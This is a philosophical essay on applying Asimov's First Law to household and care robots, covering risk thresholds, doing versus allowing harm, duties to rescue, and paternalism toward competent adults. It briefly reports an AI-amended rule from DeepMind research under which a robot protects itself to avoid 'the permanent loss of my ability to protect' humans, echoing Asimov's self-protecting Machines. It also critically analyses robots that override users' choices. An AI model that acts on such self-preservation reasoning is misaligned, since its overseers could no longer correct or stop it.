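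The more serious problem is that small risks add up. Suppose the girl wants to climb a taller tree three times in one afternoon, and each climb carries a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious fall. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the robot may allow each climb. But the chance of at least one serious fall over the three climbs is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5 per cent, so the robot must not allow all three. Whether it has to step in therefore depends on whether its software assesses each climb separately or the afternoon as a whole, and the facts about the girl and the tree don't determine which it should do.

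Jackson and Smith made the same point with two skiers and two avalanches. The chance that each skier is innocent may be low enough to permit shooting that skier, while the chance that at least one is innocent is too high to permit shooting both. They returned to the subject in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016).

Huemer noticed that a strict duty to act has the opposite problem. Suppose the robot can spend the evening reading to the grandfather, or give up half the reading to check the cellar stairs and the other half to check the attic ladder. Each check has a 0.6 per cent chance of preventing a serious injury, which is below the threshold, so neither is worth the interruption if the grandfather enjoys the reading enough. Together, though, the two checks have about a 1.2 per cent chance, which is above the threshold, so the robot must make both. The First Law contains both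 a prohibition and a duty to act, so a robot with a threshold could run into both problems.

A manufacturer would notice the problem long before a family did, because small risks add up across many robots. If each of a million household robots ignores a one-in-100,000 chance of a serious injury every day, the manufacturer should expect about ten serious injuries a day, even though no robot ever exceeds its threshold. Huemer's own example is a criminal court, which would never convict anyone if it required certainty, but will almost certainly punish some innocent people if it accepts less.

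### Can a threshold be rescued?

One reply is that the rule protects individuals rather than groups. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argued in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that each person has a claim against being harmed, but two people together have no additional claim. If the shot at each skier is permissible, then no one has a claim against the two shots together. This reply would also help the manufacturer, since each customer runs only a tiny risk on a given day.

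It doesn't help with the tree, because all three climbs endanger the same girl. A designer could apply the threshold to her total risk over a day, a year or a whole childhood. But almost any active child's risk will exceed 1 per cent over a whole childhood, so the robot would again forbid nearly everything.

Tarsney tried to remove the arbitrariness by deriving the threshold from a principle about rational choice. The principle rules out an option if some alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. In the simplest version of the promise case, this forbids going to the game only if the probability of a promise is at least one half. That threshold isn't arbitrary, but it is far too high for physical danger. By itself, the argument wouldn't forbid a robot from ignoring a 40 per cent chance that a child will fall off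 a roof.

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) explained why the problem is hard to solve. If some amount of good can justify a small risk of breaking a rule, a larger amount should presumably justify a larger risk, and then the rule is no longer absolute. Barrington proposed a model called Filtered Maximization to avoid this result.

Lee-Stronach's answer is the most relevant to robots. He proved that a strict rule can't satisfy a set of reasonable conditions if it judges each act without comparing it to the alternatives. The conditions include permitting some risks, forbidding others, and giving the same verdict on morally equivalent acts. A strict rule can avoid this result by comparing the options. For example, it could absolutely forbid any act that doesn't minimize a certain kind of wrong.

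The absolute reading of the inaction clause is the kind of rule that fails, since it counts every preventable harm as a violation, whatever else the robot could have done. Under the minimising reading, the verdict depends on how the robot's options compare. But Lee-Stronach was interested in minimising wrongful treatment of people, not total harm, so a robot that followed his kind of rule might still refuse to shove the neighbour.

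### A machine amends the First Law

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind had an AI model look for gaps in Asimov's laws and repair them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, describe a process that repeats three steps:

1. The model takes a rule and invents a situation in which following it goes wrong.
2. The model writes an amendment to deal with that situation.
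3. It repeats both steps until it can't find another such situation.

The problem situation for the First Law was a patient who needs surgery to survive. A robot that follows the law strictly may refuse to operate because it "may not injure a human being". The conflict is the same as in the vaccination case, but the stakes are higher. The model's amendment relaxed the law's absolute wording by adding the idea of minimising harm, which may allow the robot to operate. For difficult medical cases, Clarke had suggested the simpler solution of keeping robots out of the operating theatre.

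The amendment may fix the surgery case, but amending the laws didn't improve them overall. Sermanet and colleagues asked a model whether various instructions would violate the laws, and compared its answers with people's judgements of whether the instructions were undesirable. The answers matched people's judgements 85.1 per cent of the time with the original Three Laws, 83.0 per cent after one round of amendments and 81.5 per cent after ten. In a harder test, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad while still obeying its rules. Agreement was then 65.1 per cent with the original laws, 56.5 per cent after one round and 54.0 per cent after ten.

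The process rewrote all three laws, so the First Law may not be responsible for the drop. Many of the questions were about everyday hazards, where a plain prohibition works well and an amendment written with surgery in mind doesn't help. The larger drop in the harder test fits the researchers' suspicion that general rules depend heavily on the judgment of the model applying them. "Minimise harm" is little protection if the model misidentifies what is harmful. Amending did help several other sets of rules, and a four-law version that included the Zeroth Law improved from 71.4 to 100 per cent on a small test of seven dangerous driving situations.

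Sermanet and colleagues warned that maximising the overall good could have needless bad effects on individuals, and an amended rule in a companion paper, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), shows how this might happen. The original rule was that a robot should not initiate violence against humans except in immediate self-defence. The fourth amendment turned this into a long paragraph that requires the robot to "minimize overall harm" and, if people give it conflicting instructions, to save as many lives as possible.

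The new paragraph also requires the robot to put human safety ahead of its own, unless doing so would cause "the permanent loss of my ability to protect and preserve human life". In a 1950 Asimov story, the Machines reach the same conclusion and begin to protect themselves for humanity's sake.

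## Is allowing harm as bad as causing it, for a person or for a robot?

The First Law prohibits both causing harm and allowing it, but people rarely hold each other to that standard. Sending poisoned food to people in a famine is murder, but most people send nothing and aren't considered murderers.

### Why injuring might be worse

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, used that comparison to separate *negative duties*, such as the duty not to kill or rob, from *positive duties*, such as the duty to look after one's children. Philippa Foot argued that negative duties are generally stronger, and that this explains why people judge two cases so differently:

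- The driver of a runaway tram can steer onto a track where five men are working or onto one where there is a single man.
- A judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless he produces the culprit for a crime. He doesn't know who did it, but he could frame an innocent man and have him executed.

Most people think the driver should steer towards the single man but are appalled by the judge's plan, although both actions would result in one death instead of five. Foot argues that the driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would be injuring someone to help others.

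The same distinction separates two choices that the minimising reading treats alike. When the robot leaves the boy's finger in the drawer and goes to the pan of oil, it is choosing whom to help. Foot's example is a scarce drug that could save either one patient who needs the whole dose or five who need a fifth each. When the robot shoves a neighbour into the path of the oil, it injures one person to help others, like a doctor who kills somebody to make a serum from the body. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* criticises "minimise harm" rules for vehicles on similar grounds.

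Foot's cases show that people draw this line, but not that they are right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out Warren Quinn's defence of it. Quinn argued that if others were allowed to injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over his own body, which would in effect belong "to the human community". Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that people need some specially protected rights, and doesn't explain why these should be rights against injury and not, say, rights concerning the upper half of the body.

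Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tried to fill that gap with two cases about Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In the first, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush Victor. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late. Most people think Bob may not push the boulder in the first case but may drive on in the second.

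Woollard's explanation is that a body belongs to someone only if that person has both a protection against being harmed and a permission not to help others. If Bob could push the boulder, Victor's body wouldn't really be Victor's. If Bob had to stop and die, Bob's body wouldn't be his own, because Victor's needs would come first. Neither rule is absolute, and Woollard accepts that a driver may have to take a heart attack victim to hospital even if this seriously damages the car. But because the protection is for the person who might get hurt and the permission is for the person who might have to help, a robot could lack the permission while everyone around it keeps the protection.

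### Two drownings in a bath

Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, thought the distinction between killing and letting die had no moral importance in itself. In his example, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he comes in, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

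James Rachels designed the cases to differ only in that Smith kills someone and Jones lets someone die. If killing were worse in itself, Jones could partly defend himself by saying that he just stood there, but nobody would accept that defence. Rachels thought killing seems worse because most killers we hear about have terrible motives, while those we hear about who let someone die are usually doctors acting out of kindness.

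Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction between causing and allowing harm, argued that one pair of cases can't show that the distinction never matters. Rachels assumes that a factor which matters anywhere must matter everywhere, as if each factor added a fixed amount to an act's wrongness, but factors might combine in some other way. And if one matched pair were enough, someone could prove the opposite with a pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die.

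Quinn's reply is more useful to a robot's designer. He thought the distinction between causing and allowing harm concerned how much it takes to justify an act, not how much blame an unjustified act deserves. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a house without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so it isn't surprising that they look equally wicked. A designer has to decide what would justify a robot in injuring someone and what would justify it in standing by, and comparing Smith with Jones can't settle that.

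Kagan himself attacks the idea that anyone can properly draw the line between doing and allowing harm. One possible test is whether the harm would have happened if the person had never existed. This test fails in the case of a king who refuses to feed his spendthrift younger brother, who starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, yet the king plainly let him die and didn't kill him. A test based on what would have happened if the king had behaved differently is worse, because every failure to rescue then counts as doing harm.

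Woollard's distinction between doing and allowing harm depends on who owns what. If Bob drives his own car out of the boulder's path, he merely allows the harm to Victor, but if he drives Victor's car out of the way, he does the harm. The distinction gives an odd answer about the robot that lets go of a child's bicycle. Letting go is allowing harm if the robot belongs to a neighbour and was helping out, but it is more like driving away Victor's car if the family bought the robot to look after the girl. The robot's hand moves the same way in both cases, so its program would need to take account of who owns the robot.

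### How much an unlimited duty asks

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) argues that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Singer illustrated this principle with someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. Almost everyone accepts that this person ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. The principle makes no exception for victims who are far away or for cases where other people could help instead. Singer concluded that people who buy clothes they don't need, when the money could keep refugees in Bengal from starving, are doing something wrong.

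The case of the child drowning in a pond is good evidence that people have some duty to rescue, but it doesn't show that this duty is as strong as the duty not to drown a child. Foot could accept a duty to rescue without changing her view. Comparing the strength of the two duties would take a case in which the rescuer has to push somebody else into the water to reach the child.

The usual objection to Singer is that he asks too much. He agreed that, given the state of the world, his argument implied that people ought to work full time at relieving great suffering. He saw this as a criticism of ordinary standards, not of his argument.

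The inaction clause, read absolutely, is even more demanding than Singer's principle. Singer's principle covers only very bad things and does not apply when preventing them would mean giving up something significant. The absolute reading has neither limit. A nurse bound by it could never go home, because there would always be another patient to turn over or another visitor to warn about the wet floor. On Woollard's account, her body would no longer belong to her.

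Singer also considered the objection that if everyone who could help did their duty by giving as much as possible, the refugees would receive more than they could use and some of the sacrifices would be wasted. He replied that this happens only when people act at the same time without knowing what the others are doing. Robots could tell each other which of them is going to help, but if they didn't, every robot on a street might run to the same child.

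### What the law asks of bystanders

English law distinguishes causing harm from allowing it roughly as Foot did. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court worked from assumed facts. A driver skidded on black ice before dawn and tried to flag down other cars to warn them. The police came, cleared the debris, and left without dealing with the ice, taking their "slow" sign with them. About twenty minutes later another car skidded on the same patch and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both drivers died.

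Tindall's widow sued the police for negligence, and the court unanimously ruled against her. It held that people are generally liable for making matters worse, but not for failing to protect someone from injury. The same rule applies to the police, even though protecting the public is part of their job.

Most other European countries do punish a failure to rescue, though Borysiak (2024), in *Tort liability for a failure to render assistance in a comparative perspective*, notes that they use criminal law and not private law directly. In Germany, bystanders commit an offence if they fail to help in an accident or emergency when help is necessary and they can reasonably give it, in particular without considerable danger to themselves and without neglecting other important duties. The maximum penalty is a year in prison. In Switzerland the maximum is three years, under Article 128 of the *Swiss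 Criminal Code of 21 December 1937*, which applies to anyone who unreasonably fails to help someone they have injured or someone in immediate danger of death.

Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* describes a case that probably fell under the German provision. An 83-year-old man fell in a bank and lay unconscious beside the cash machines while four customers walked past. A fifth eventually called an ambulance. A court in Essen fined three of the four between €2,400 and €3,600, although a medical report found that the man would have died anyway. The inaction clause is more lenient than the German court was, because a robot that walked past a man it couldn't have saved would not break the clause.

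In every other respect, these laws require far less than the clause does. They apply to emergencies, so they don't require anyone to keep a stranger's child from grazing a knee, and they take into account the risk to the helper.

The law is stricter with people in certain roles. According to the divers' organisation DAN Europe, English law recognises a duty to help between parent and child, school and pupil, and host and guest. SCC Online's *Just a Bystander or a Good Samaritan?* adds jailers and shopkeepers, and explains that under the common law anyone whose actions endanger someone must help that person, even a stranger.

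### When the bystander is a robot

A robot has no personal projects or children, so the objection that a duty to prevent harm leaves the helper no life of their own doesn't apply to it.

Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* applies this to driverless cars, using a case by Geoff Keeling. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. An empty driverless car can either brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd. Keeling thought it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard doesn't settle whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible, but argues that if it is, requiring it wouldn't be too demanding. The car's body doesn't belong to it as a person's does. Its programmers aren't giving up their bodies either, and they have to program some response in any case.

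A robot's help may still burden other people. If the car carries a passenger, using it to block a crash puts the passenger in danger. If a family's robot goes off to patrol the next street, the family loses the help it paid for, and the robot may be away when the oil starts to slide. But Woollard thinks that people have a much weaker claim to withhold their property than their bodies, and that a society could require driverless cars to prevent deaths as a condition of using the roads. It would be hard to object to a similar condition for household robots when a stranger's life is at stake, but easier if the stranger would only stub a toe.

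The protection against injury carries over from people to robots much better. Woollard imagines a driverless car rushing a passenger to hospital along a narrow road, with a pedestrian trapped ahead. If the car stops, the passenger will die from the delay, and if it doesn't, it will crush the pedestrian. One person dies either way, so counting deaths can't decide the matter, but Woollard thinks the car clearly must stop, because the pedestrian's body still belongs to the pedestrian even if nobody is driving.

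A sceptic could reply that a robot may be more like lightning, which doesn't violate anyone's rights, than like a murderer. Woollard discusses an argument of this kind by Talbot, Jenkins and Purves. They hold that machines without consciousness aren't agents, so their behaviour can be morally judged only by its results, and that machines that maximise good results would produce the best ones. On this view, the robot doesn't wrong the neighbour it shoves in front of the oil.

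But somebody designed the robot to shove people, and even Talbot and colleagues find it hard to see how building a machine to kill someone is less wrong than killing her oneself. Woollard adds that we already treat ordinary cars as extensions of their drivers. If a car skids into a pedestrian while the driver sits frozen at the wheel, we say the driver hit the pedestrian. We could adopt a similar convention for robots and their makers or owners, or treat the robot itself as an agent for this purpose.

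Defenders of a single prohibition can still ask why two people should be burned so that one neighbour can be left alone, when no helper's freedom is at stake. The other side's best answer is Quinn's argument, which doesn't depend on the robot having a life of its own. If a robot may use anyone's body whenever that reduces the total harm, it may treat any visitor to the house as a possible shield.

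Giving injury too much extra weight would cause a different problem. Mogensen and MacAskill, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that almost anything we do may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should apparently do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour could be expected beforehand to increase someone's risk. Her reply deals with unforeseeable harm in the distant future, but a robot would still need a threshold for everyday risks.

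### A robot with a carer's job

A manufacturer can give a robot a stronger duty to help by selling it as a carer. Foot observed that a man who lets his child starve may be guilty of murder, just as if he had poisoned the child. A robot bought to look after children has duties closer to those of a parent or a school than to those of a customer walking through a bank.

A robot's presence also changes what other people do. In *Tindall*, the UK Supreme Court accepted for the first time that someone can be liable for stopping another person's attempt at a rescue or warning, if they could have foreseen that effect. The claim failed because the police had no reason to know that the first driver had been warning others. A robot's manufacturer could more easily foresee that people would rely on the robot. A father who would have sat beside the paddling pool may go indoors because the robot is there,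 and if the robot then does nothing while the toddler drowns, the child is worse off than if the family had never bought it.

This supports a strong duty towards the household, but the First Law covers every human being. For strangers, something like the German rule may be enough. A robot could rarely refuse because of danger to itself, but it might well have another important duty, such as watching the toddler.

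Even a carer's duty to help is weaker than the duty not to injure. Foot pointed out that parents may not commit murder to feed their starving children, although no duty to help is stricter than theirs. So a robot responsible for the girl still may not use the neighbour as her shield. This counts against putting both duties in one law without ranking them.

The injury clause can rank above the inaction clause without being absolute, since Woollard claims only that doing harm is significantly harder to justify than allowing it. Suppose the robot bruises the neighbour's arm as it pushes past to reach the pan. It has done a small harm to one person to prevent serious burns to another, and few people in the neighbour's position would object.

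The protection against injury also limits what a robot may do to the person it is trying to help. On Woollard's account, people have protection against unwanted effects on their bodies and belongings, as well as against wounds. If the robot grips the grandfather's arm to keep him off the icy cliff path, it may prevent a fall, but it also does something to him against his wishes.

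## When may a robot stop an adult from taking a chosen risk?

In a 2017 article for The Conversation, the philosopher Tom Sorell defended the choice of people like the grandfather to risk a fall. He pointed out that falling is an everyday hazard after the age of 65, and argued that an older person can rationally prefer the after-effects of a fall to a life of heavy monitoring and protection from all danger. He objected to the First Law because a robot would break it by deferring to this judgement and letting its user set off on a steep walk.

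He proposed instead that everyone, including family and robots, should respect a competent adult's decision if it results in only minor injury. They should neither stop the person from acting nor tell anyone else about the decision.

The ban on telling others matters because a report may lead someone else to stop the adult. If a robot opens the door for the grandfather and then messages his daughter, she may hide his boots the next day. Jenkins and Draper (2015) warned that assisting older people often differs from assisting their carers, because the two groups can be in serious conflict, and that a robot can make the conflict worse. A grandfather who knows that the robot reports every outing may also start leaving it at home, where it can't help him if he falls. Calling an ambulance once he is lying on the path is different, since he presumably wants one.

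Sorell's rule covers only competent adults, and it requires the robot to accommodate risk-taking only "within limits". It also depends on the robot's purpose. Sorell had in mind robots whose overriding purpose is to help older people live independently, and he thought Asimov's laws were appropriate for a robot whose main goal is to keep an older person safe. Whoever chooses the goal therefore has a lot of power, since that choice could determine whether the robot lets a man leave his home or bolts the door. In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) had taken a firmer position. They gave autonomy priority among the purposes of a home robot for frail older people with *capacity*, the ability to make their own decisions.

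### Why should the size of the injury matter?

The limit to minor injury is the hardest to apply and to defend. A robot at the front door can't predict what injury will result. A slip on the cliff path might bruise the grandfather or kill him, so Sorell's rule doesn't clearly cover the walk. It also isn't obvious why the risk of a worse injury should make a free choice less free. People generally let mountaineers risk their lives, and many legal systems let a competent adult refuse life-saving treatment.

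Severity matters partly because the robot may be wrong about the man's competence. If it mistakes a confused man for a competent one, he may get a bruise on the garden steps, but on the cliff he may die. This is a good reason to check more carefully when the stakes are high, but not to overrule him once the robot has checked and found him competent.

Severe injuries also end later choices. A man who gets a bruise can decide next week that the path isn't worth it, but he can't reconsider if the fall kills him. Severe injuries burden other people more too, since his daughter might have to give up her job to nurse him, and rescuers might have to climb down the ice. A sensible grandfather would consider these effects, but they don't show that somebody else should decide for him.

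### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument against paternalism. He held that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not ..." he wrote. Others may reason with him, persuade him or beg him, but they may not force or punish him.

Mill wrote that people can harm others by failing to act, and that society may compel them to save a life or protect the defenceless. But he thought people should be held answerable for doing harm as a rule, and for failing to prevent it only as an exception, a distinction that is absent from Asimov's First Law.

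Under Mill's principle, the robot may argue with the grandfather about the ice, but it must then let him go. If he wants to take his six-year-old granddaughter, the robot may stop him, because the danger is now to her as well. It is harder to say whether his daughter's worry, or the nursing she might have to do, also justifies stopping him. Mill admitted that whatever affects a person may affect others through him, but he protected conduct that affects only that person "directly, and in the first instance". Without such a limit, almost no decision would be a person's own, since nearly everyone has somebody who would be upset by their death.

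In Mill's best-known example, an official sees a man starting to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn him. Mill argues that the official may seize the man and turn him back. This does not really infringe his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and he does not want to fall into the river. But if there is only a danger of harm and not a certainty, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should then only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

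If part of the cliff path collapsed overnight and the grandfather is about to step into the gap unaware, the robot may grab him, just as the official may seize the man on the bridge. But the grandfather knows about the ordinary ice, and it only makes a fall possible, so Mill would allow the robot to do no more than warn him.

The man's ignorance of the danger matters more in the example than the official's certainty. So a robot may still sometimes use force, even though it works with probabilities and is never quite certain of anything. If the robot estimated a 90 per cent chance that the path would give way, and the grandfather did not know of the danger, he would hardly want it to wait until it was sure.

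Mill defended this freedom by its consequences and explicitly gave up any appeal to an abstract right. He argued that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least bearable. Forty years of winter walks are strong evidence that the grandfather values them, but weaker evidence that he has judged this winter's risk correctly, because his hip is worse than it was last year.

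### Ignorance and irrationality

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exceptions into a position called *soft paternalism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), this view allows others to step in when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, to inform him or point out a flaw in his reasoning, but they must respect any voluntary choice he then makes. In the encyclopedia's version of Mill's example, the man on the bridge speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knew about the danger, and would let him cross if he did, even if he wanted to die. A *hard paternalist* thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

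Under soft paternalism, the robot may stop the grandfather at the door only to check that he knows about the ice. If he knows that the path froze overnight, the robot lets him pass. If he believes that the council has gritted it, the robot may block the doorway until he learns otherwise. It may not keep blocking him on the grounds that a view of the sea isn't worth a broken hip, because that would be correcting his values rather than a factual mistake.

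The outcome then depends on how the robot decides whether a choice is voluntary. Thaddeus Pope argued that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are actually hard paternalism. A programmer could easily do the same by accident. If the software treats a risky wish, such as wanting to walk on ice, as a sign of confusion, it will classify every risky choice as involuntary, and the robot will bolt the door as often as a hard paternalist would. The robot has to judge confusion by other evidence, such as whether the grandfather can describe the ice and say what he would do if he fell.

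In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly rejected the idea that autonomy is inviolable. Drawing on behavioural economics and social psychology, she argued that people are so often irrational that their free choices defeat their own goals. She concluded that in many cases a government could serve people's goals better by stopping them from acting on their decisions.

Whether Conly's argument supports bolting the door depends on what the grandfather wants. He may want above all to stay out of a nursing home, and forty years without a fall may have led him to underestimate the danger. In that case, keeping him in on the iciest days would serve his own ends, because a broken hip could put him in a nursing home. But if the morning walk is one of the things he most wants from his remaining years, bolting the door defeats his goal. Under Conly's argument, a robot can't assume that safety comes first.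 It would have to know what he wants and show that he is going about it badly.

Conly was also writing about governments. A law against a dangerous product applies to everyone, and voters can debate and repeal it. Her argument is weaker for a robot that bolts a door to stop one man, because the robot lacks that public accountability and its decision may come from software that nobody in the house has read. But the robot may have watched his gait for years, while a lawmaker knows only averages, and this knowledge of him strengthens her argument.

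### The knife drawer and the bottle

In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, Noel and Amanda Sharkey argue that a carer must keep people safe, but not by every means available. Putting someone in a straitjacket in a padded room would reliably keep them physically safe, but in most cases it would violate their rights to liberty and to protection from psychological cruelty.

They then considered a person opening a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives:

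- If it is an ordinary elderly person, it would be wrong for the carer to leap on them and restrain them.
- If the person has severe suicidal tendencies, restraint may be appropriate and even obligatory.
- If the person has dementia but is well enough to live at home, even a warning could be inappropriate and irritating, depending on how far the dementia has advanced.
- If it is a young child, the carer should take the knives away and put them out of reach.

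A defender of the minimising reading might reply that only the probability of injury differs, since a suicidal person is more likely to get hurt than someone making soup. That works for the child and the suicidal person, but less well for the person with dementia. Dementia presumably makes an accident with a knife more likely, yet the Sharkeys thought the carer should perhaps say nothing. Someone who has cooked all their life and is losing independence may lose more from being closely supervised than from cutting a thumb.

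The Sharkeys thought it would be hard to deny that a robot should stop a child or an older person from walking into heavy traffic. A robot might also take matches out of someone's hands, stand between them and a hot stove, or gently restrain them. But the same reasoning could lead a robot to take doughnuts from a child to prevent obesity, or a bottle of alcohol from an older woman in case she gets drunk and falls. The Sharkeys called this a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics".

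Two separate objections support that warning. First, the Sharkeys doubted that a robot could tell what is dangerous, because programmers can't anticipate every hazard and robots were poor at understanding social situations and predicting people's intentions. A human carer who sees a child piling up blocks under a window can guess that the child wants to reach the handle, but the Sharkeys thought a robot couldn't. They were writing about the robots of around 2010, and AI models have since become far better at interpreting a scene, so this objection is now weaker.

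The Sharkeys' other objection is about liberty, and it would remain even if robots had better perception. Using a robot to keep an older person from going where they want could amount to "imprisonment in the home without trial". Carers can already restrict someone's liberty to protect them, but legal procedures determine when, and the Sharkeys feared that technology would quietly bypass those procedures.

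The bottle example shows why the two objections should be kept separate. Even if the robot has classified the danger correctly, because the woman will get drunk and drink makes a fall more likely, she can still tell it to put the bottle back. Many people seem to think whether a robot should obey depends partly on who owns it. In a Robohub reader poll with 325 responses, more than three quarters of respondents thought a robot should at least sometimes serve an alcoholic patient a drink against doctor's orders if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if somebody else did.

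### The dignity of risk

Mill applied his principle only to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which left out anyone who still needs others to take care of them. He also left out whole societies that he considered backward, and wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them. He believed deeply in liberty, yet he could deny it to millions of people by classifying them as immature. A robot that respects only the choices of competent adults will repeat this mistake on a smaller scale if its standard of competence is prejudiced.

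Disabled people have long experience of being stopped from taking risks they have chosen. In 1972 Robert Perske, who wrote about people with intellectual disabilities, argued for the *dignity of risk*. *Dignity of risk*, an entry in A11y Paradise's accessibility glossary, describes it as the right of people with disabilities to make their own choices that involve risk, including the freedom to fail and learn from experience. Whether people learn enough from small harms is an empirical question, but Perske's idea doesn't depend entirely on the answer, because never allowing someone to take a risk in effect treats them as less than a full adult.

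In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) applied similar concerns to robots. They used the term *ableist paternalism* for help justified only by the person's disability. In their example, an older woman called María has had a stroke that affects her memory, vision and balance. She lives alone and refuses both a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives hours away, offers her a robot that will monitor her health and send him alerts, but she doesn't want it.

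If Matthew imposes the robot on his mother, its mere presence is paternalistic, and so is every alert it sends without her consent. Ghosh and colleagues thought the two should decide together, but they left open what should happen if mother and son can't agree. Matthew may be overprotective because he is prejudiced about her new impairments, but he may also be right that she could have another stroke, so calling him ableist doesn't settle the matter.

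They preferred the phrase "robot-mediated paternalism" to "robot paternalism" because people lead the design process that produces a robot's behaviour. Their definition covers any action involving a robot that aims to benefit the user when the user either doesn't want the benefit or doesn't know about the aim, so it includes more than interference against someone's will. A robotic wheelchair that overrides its user's steering would count, and so would a robot that hid the grandfather's boots on frosty mornings without telling him why.

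The disability critique doesn't always favour leaving people alone. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) warns that pursuing full functional independence for disabled people, a long-standing aim, can take control away from them, and that uncritical dependence on others risks paternalism. The paper proposes *relational sovereignty*, a recognised power to choose how one relates to others. The grandfather might prefer the robot to come along and offer an arm at the steep part of the path, provided that he is the one who asks. A robot that can only stop him or let him go alone would miss this option, which he, his daughter and his doctor could all accept.

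### Counting lost freedom as a harm

A designer who wants to keep the inaction clause could try to protect freedom by counting its loss as a harm. The clause would then seem to limit what the robot may do to prevent harm, because bolting the door to prevent one harm would impose another. The robot would even have to help if somebody else bolted the door, since leaving the grandfather locked in would allow him to come to harm.

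If confining the man counts as harming him, the absolute reading produces another deadlock, because the robot breaks the rule both by keeping him in and by letting him slip. On the minimising reading, the robot only weighs his loss of freedom against the risk of a fall, so it still bolts the door once the path is icy enough.

Giving lost freedom a higher score won't necessarily help, because injuries also take away freedom. Suppose the robot again scores a lost walk at 10 and a broken hip at 500, but now also counts the 180 days that the hip would keep the grandfather indoors, at 10 each. The total harm from a broken hip is then 500 for the injury plus 1,800 for the confinement, or 2,300. A 1 per cent chance of that is an expected harm of 23, which is more than the 10 he loses by staying in today, so the robot bolts the door to protect his freedom. Doubling the score for a lost day strengthens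 the case for keeping him in, since the expected harm of walking rises to 41 while the harm of staying in rises only to 20.

Some philosophers think that protecting a person's long-run autonomy can justify restricting it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of banning drugs that destroy the mind, and compares it to Mill's view that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery. Mill argued that a man who does this gives up all future use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. But the grandfather isn't agreeing to lose his freedom, as a man who sells himself into slavery is. He is agreeing to a walk that carries a small chance of losing some freedom afterwards. If that chance justified stopping him, hardly any risky choice would be safe from interference.

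The calculation also treats a day indoors with a broken hip as the same loss as a day behind a bolted door. Some political philosophers would object, because they understand freedom as *non-domination*. On this view, people are unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. A robot that calculates every morning whether to let the grandfather out therefore dominates him even if it opens the door every time, whereas ice that keeps him indoors does not. Counting lost walks would miss this domination, because he could be dominated without losing any.

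Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes two liberal arguments against paternalism. The practical argument is that permitting paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run. The autonomy argument is that paternalism violates a right, whatever its consequences. Much of the harm done by paternalism comes from mistakes, so the practical argument gets weaker as robots get better at predicting falls, while the autonomy argument is unaffected. A designer who counts lost freedom as a harm is relying on the practical argument, and may find that each improvement in the robot's forecasts leaves the grandfather with fewer mornings out.

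A designer who accepts such a right would leave the walk out of the calculation. The inaction clause would not cover a harm that a competent adult knowingly chooses to risk for himself, so the robot could let him out even on the iciest days. Some people will then die on walks that a robot could have prevented, and their families will ask why it didn't. The approach also depends heavily on how "competent" and "knowingly" are defined.

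### From a warning to a bolted door

So far the robot has mostly had to choose between opening the door and bolting it, but real interventions come in degrees. The conditions in this ranking mostly follow Mill and Feinberg, with the Sharkeys' demand for due process added at the end.

| Intervention | On the frosty morning | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The robot mentions that the path froze overnight. | He might not know. |
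| Persuading | It suggests waiting until the sun is on the path. | He hasn't yet given a clear answer. |
| Rearranging | It puts his spiked boots by the door. | He can see what it is doing and ignore it. |
| Reporting | It messages his daughter. | He has agreed, or he is in danger and unable to decide. |
| Holding briefly | It catches his arm because part of the path has gone. | He seems unaware of a serious danger, and there is no time to explain. |
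| Confining | It bolts the door. | He can't make this decision, the danger is serious, and someone with legal authority has approved it. |

Conly would let a robot move further down the table for a competent adult if it had good evidence that he was defeating his own goals. Sorell would be stricter about reporting when only a minor injury is at stake.

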